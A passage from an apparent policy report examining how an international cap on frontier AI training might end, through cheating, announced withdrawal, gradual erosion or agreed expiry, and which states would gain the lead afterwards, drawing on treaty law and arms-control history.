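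The old ranking would not return completely, because nobody can take back published methods. China would still know how to build models at the frontier and probably how to make the best chips. A violator could also copy its newest model out of its data centres before they were destroyed, then use it to lead the rebuilding. Companies whose governments let them use the stored chips would gain the advantage, even if others had built better data centres during the deal.

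If Europe caught up as a third AI power and placed some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would depend on China to destroy them. Forethought warns that China and Europe could then race together while the United States was unable to stop them.

Governments could avoid much of the problem by limiting chips from the start and letting methods improve slowly. Countries that restarted would then need time to build more computing power, which would give their rivals more time to react. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, although he worries that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. AI Futures Project also grants that this approach would be easier to enforce.

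#### How often the question might arise

Friedman reports that the Plan A team puts the chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at 48%. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about 6% a year, or 18% over a 36-month pause. These figures include impairment, so they overstate the chance of an open race.

Kokotajlo describes several ways the deal could break down. A country might openly ignore the others' objections, or stop letting them see what it was doing. A war over something else, such as Taiwan, might end cooperation. His greatest fear is that well-informed regulators will approve something dangerous, in which case there may be no warning to act on.

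### How the ending changes the response

The four endings differ in how easily a government can justify a response and persuade others to join it. The comparison below is this report's own, based on treaty law, the history Roberts recounts and the incentives in Gan's model.

| Ending | Legal ground for a response | Evidence | Unity among other states | Most likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
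| Discovered cheating | Material breach | Often secret or disputed | Strong only among those that feel threatened | Argument and sanctions, then a restart by the state most at risk |
| Announced withdrawal | None against a lawful exit, but others may leave too | Clear | Divided over the leaver's reasons | An early restart by rivals |
| Gradual erosion | No clear breach | Many small, ambiguous signs | Weak, because some members benefit | Waiting, or using the same loophole |
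| Agreed expiry | No breach, and nobody is bound any longer | Clear | No common rule left to defend | A restart by everyone who is ready |

A compliant state has its strongest legal case for no longer observing the cap when it discovers cheating. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a state commits a material breach if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, and secret training far above the limit would surely qualify. In a two-party treaty, such a breach frees the other party from its obligations, as an unlawful withdrawal does. In a larger treaty, the remaining members can end the treaty by unanimous agreement. A single member can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every member's position, as a secret lead in AI probably would.

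Article 60 only releases the victim from the treaty and gives it no right to attack the violator. Scher and colleagues try to fill this gap by providing for sabotage and military strikes in their draft treaty itself. The UN Security Council could authorise force, but the United States and China could each veto this.

Evidence may be a bigger obstacle than law. Iklé thought that proof of a violation had to strike the public as "authoritative and impartial". Roberts describes how the Reagan administration failed to convince allies of its "Yellow Rain" allegations that the Soviet Union and its proxies had used chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The Clinton administration later bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan and could not persuade critics that the plant had made weapons. Roberts adds that other governments often find it easier to argue about American evidence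 than to join in punishing the accused.

Compliant states are also less willing to act when the violation doesn't threaten them. Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. A country with no frontier developers might react similarly to a hidden Chinese or American project, especially if it bought AI services from the violator. The violator gets further ahead while the others argue. A restart needs only one government's consent, so the most threatened state would probably choose it. The lead would then go to whoever had the most usable chips.

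If a state announces its withdrawal, other governments can be certain that it is leaving. They may disagree about whether its reasons are good, but a rival can prepare its own programme without settling that question. The rival's leaders would also find it hard to justify inaction to their voters or party. An announced withdrawal is therefore the ending most likely to lead to an early restart, which favours countries and companies that already have large fleets of chips running.

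Destruction is harder to justify against a state that has followed the exit rules. Under Plan A, the leaver would have a strong motive to disable the rival's kill switches or send troops to protect its foreign data centres before announcing its exit. The rival's first warning might therefore be these preparations, and it would have to decide whether to strike while it still could, even though the leaver might not yet have broken the cap.

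Erosion is the ending least likely to provoke a strong response. Roberts notes that treaties on biological weapons allow defensive work but ban offensive work, and that the line between them is unclear. The line between permitted product development and forbidden capability research may be just as hard to draw. A government that objected would have no clear breach to cite, and companies in some allied countries might be profiting from the same loophole. It would probably wait, complain or let its own developers do the same. The lead would then pass to the developers with the best methods, or to those whose governments interpreted the rules most loosely.

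After a cap expires by agreement, a country needs no justification to restart, and attacking a rival's data centres would be an act of aggression because the rival would have violated nothing. The countries would therefore keep every chip they had accumulated. If a cap like Plan A's lapsed in 2040, the race that followed could be much faster than one after a breach that led to the destruction of the new data centres. The members could agree in advance to dismantle part of their stocks before the expiry, but the country with the most chips would have the strongest reason to refuse, because it would lose its main advantage.
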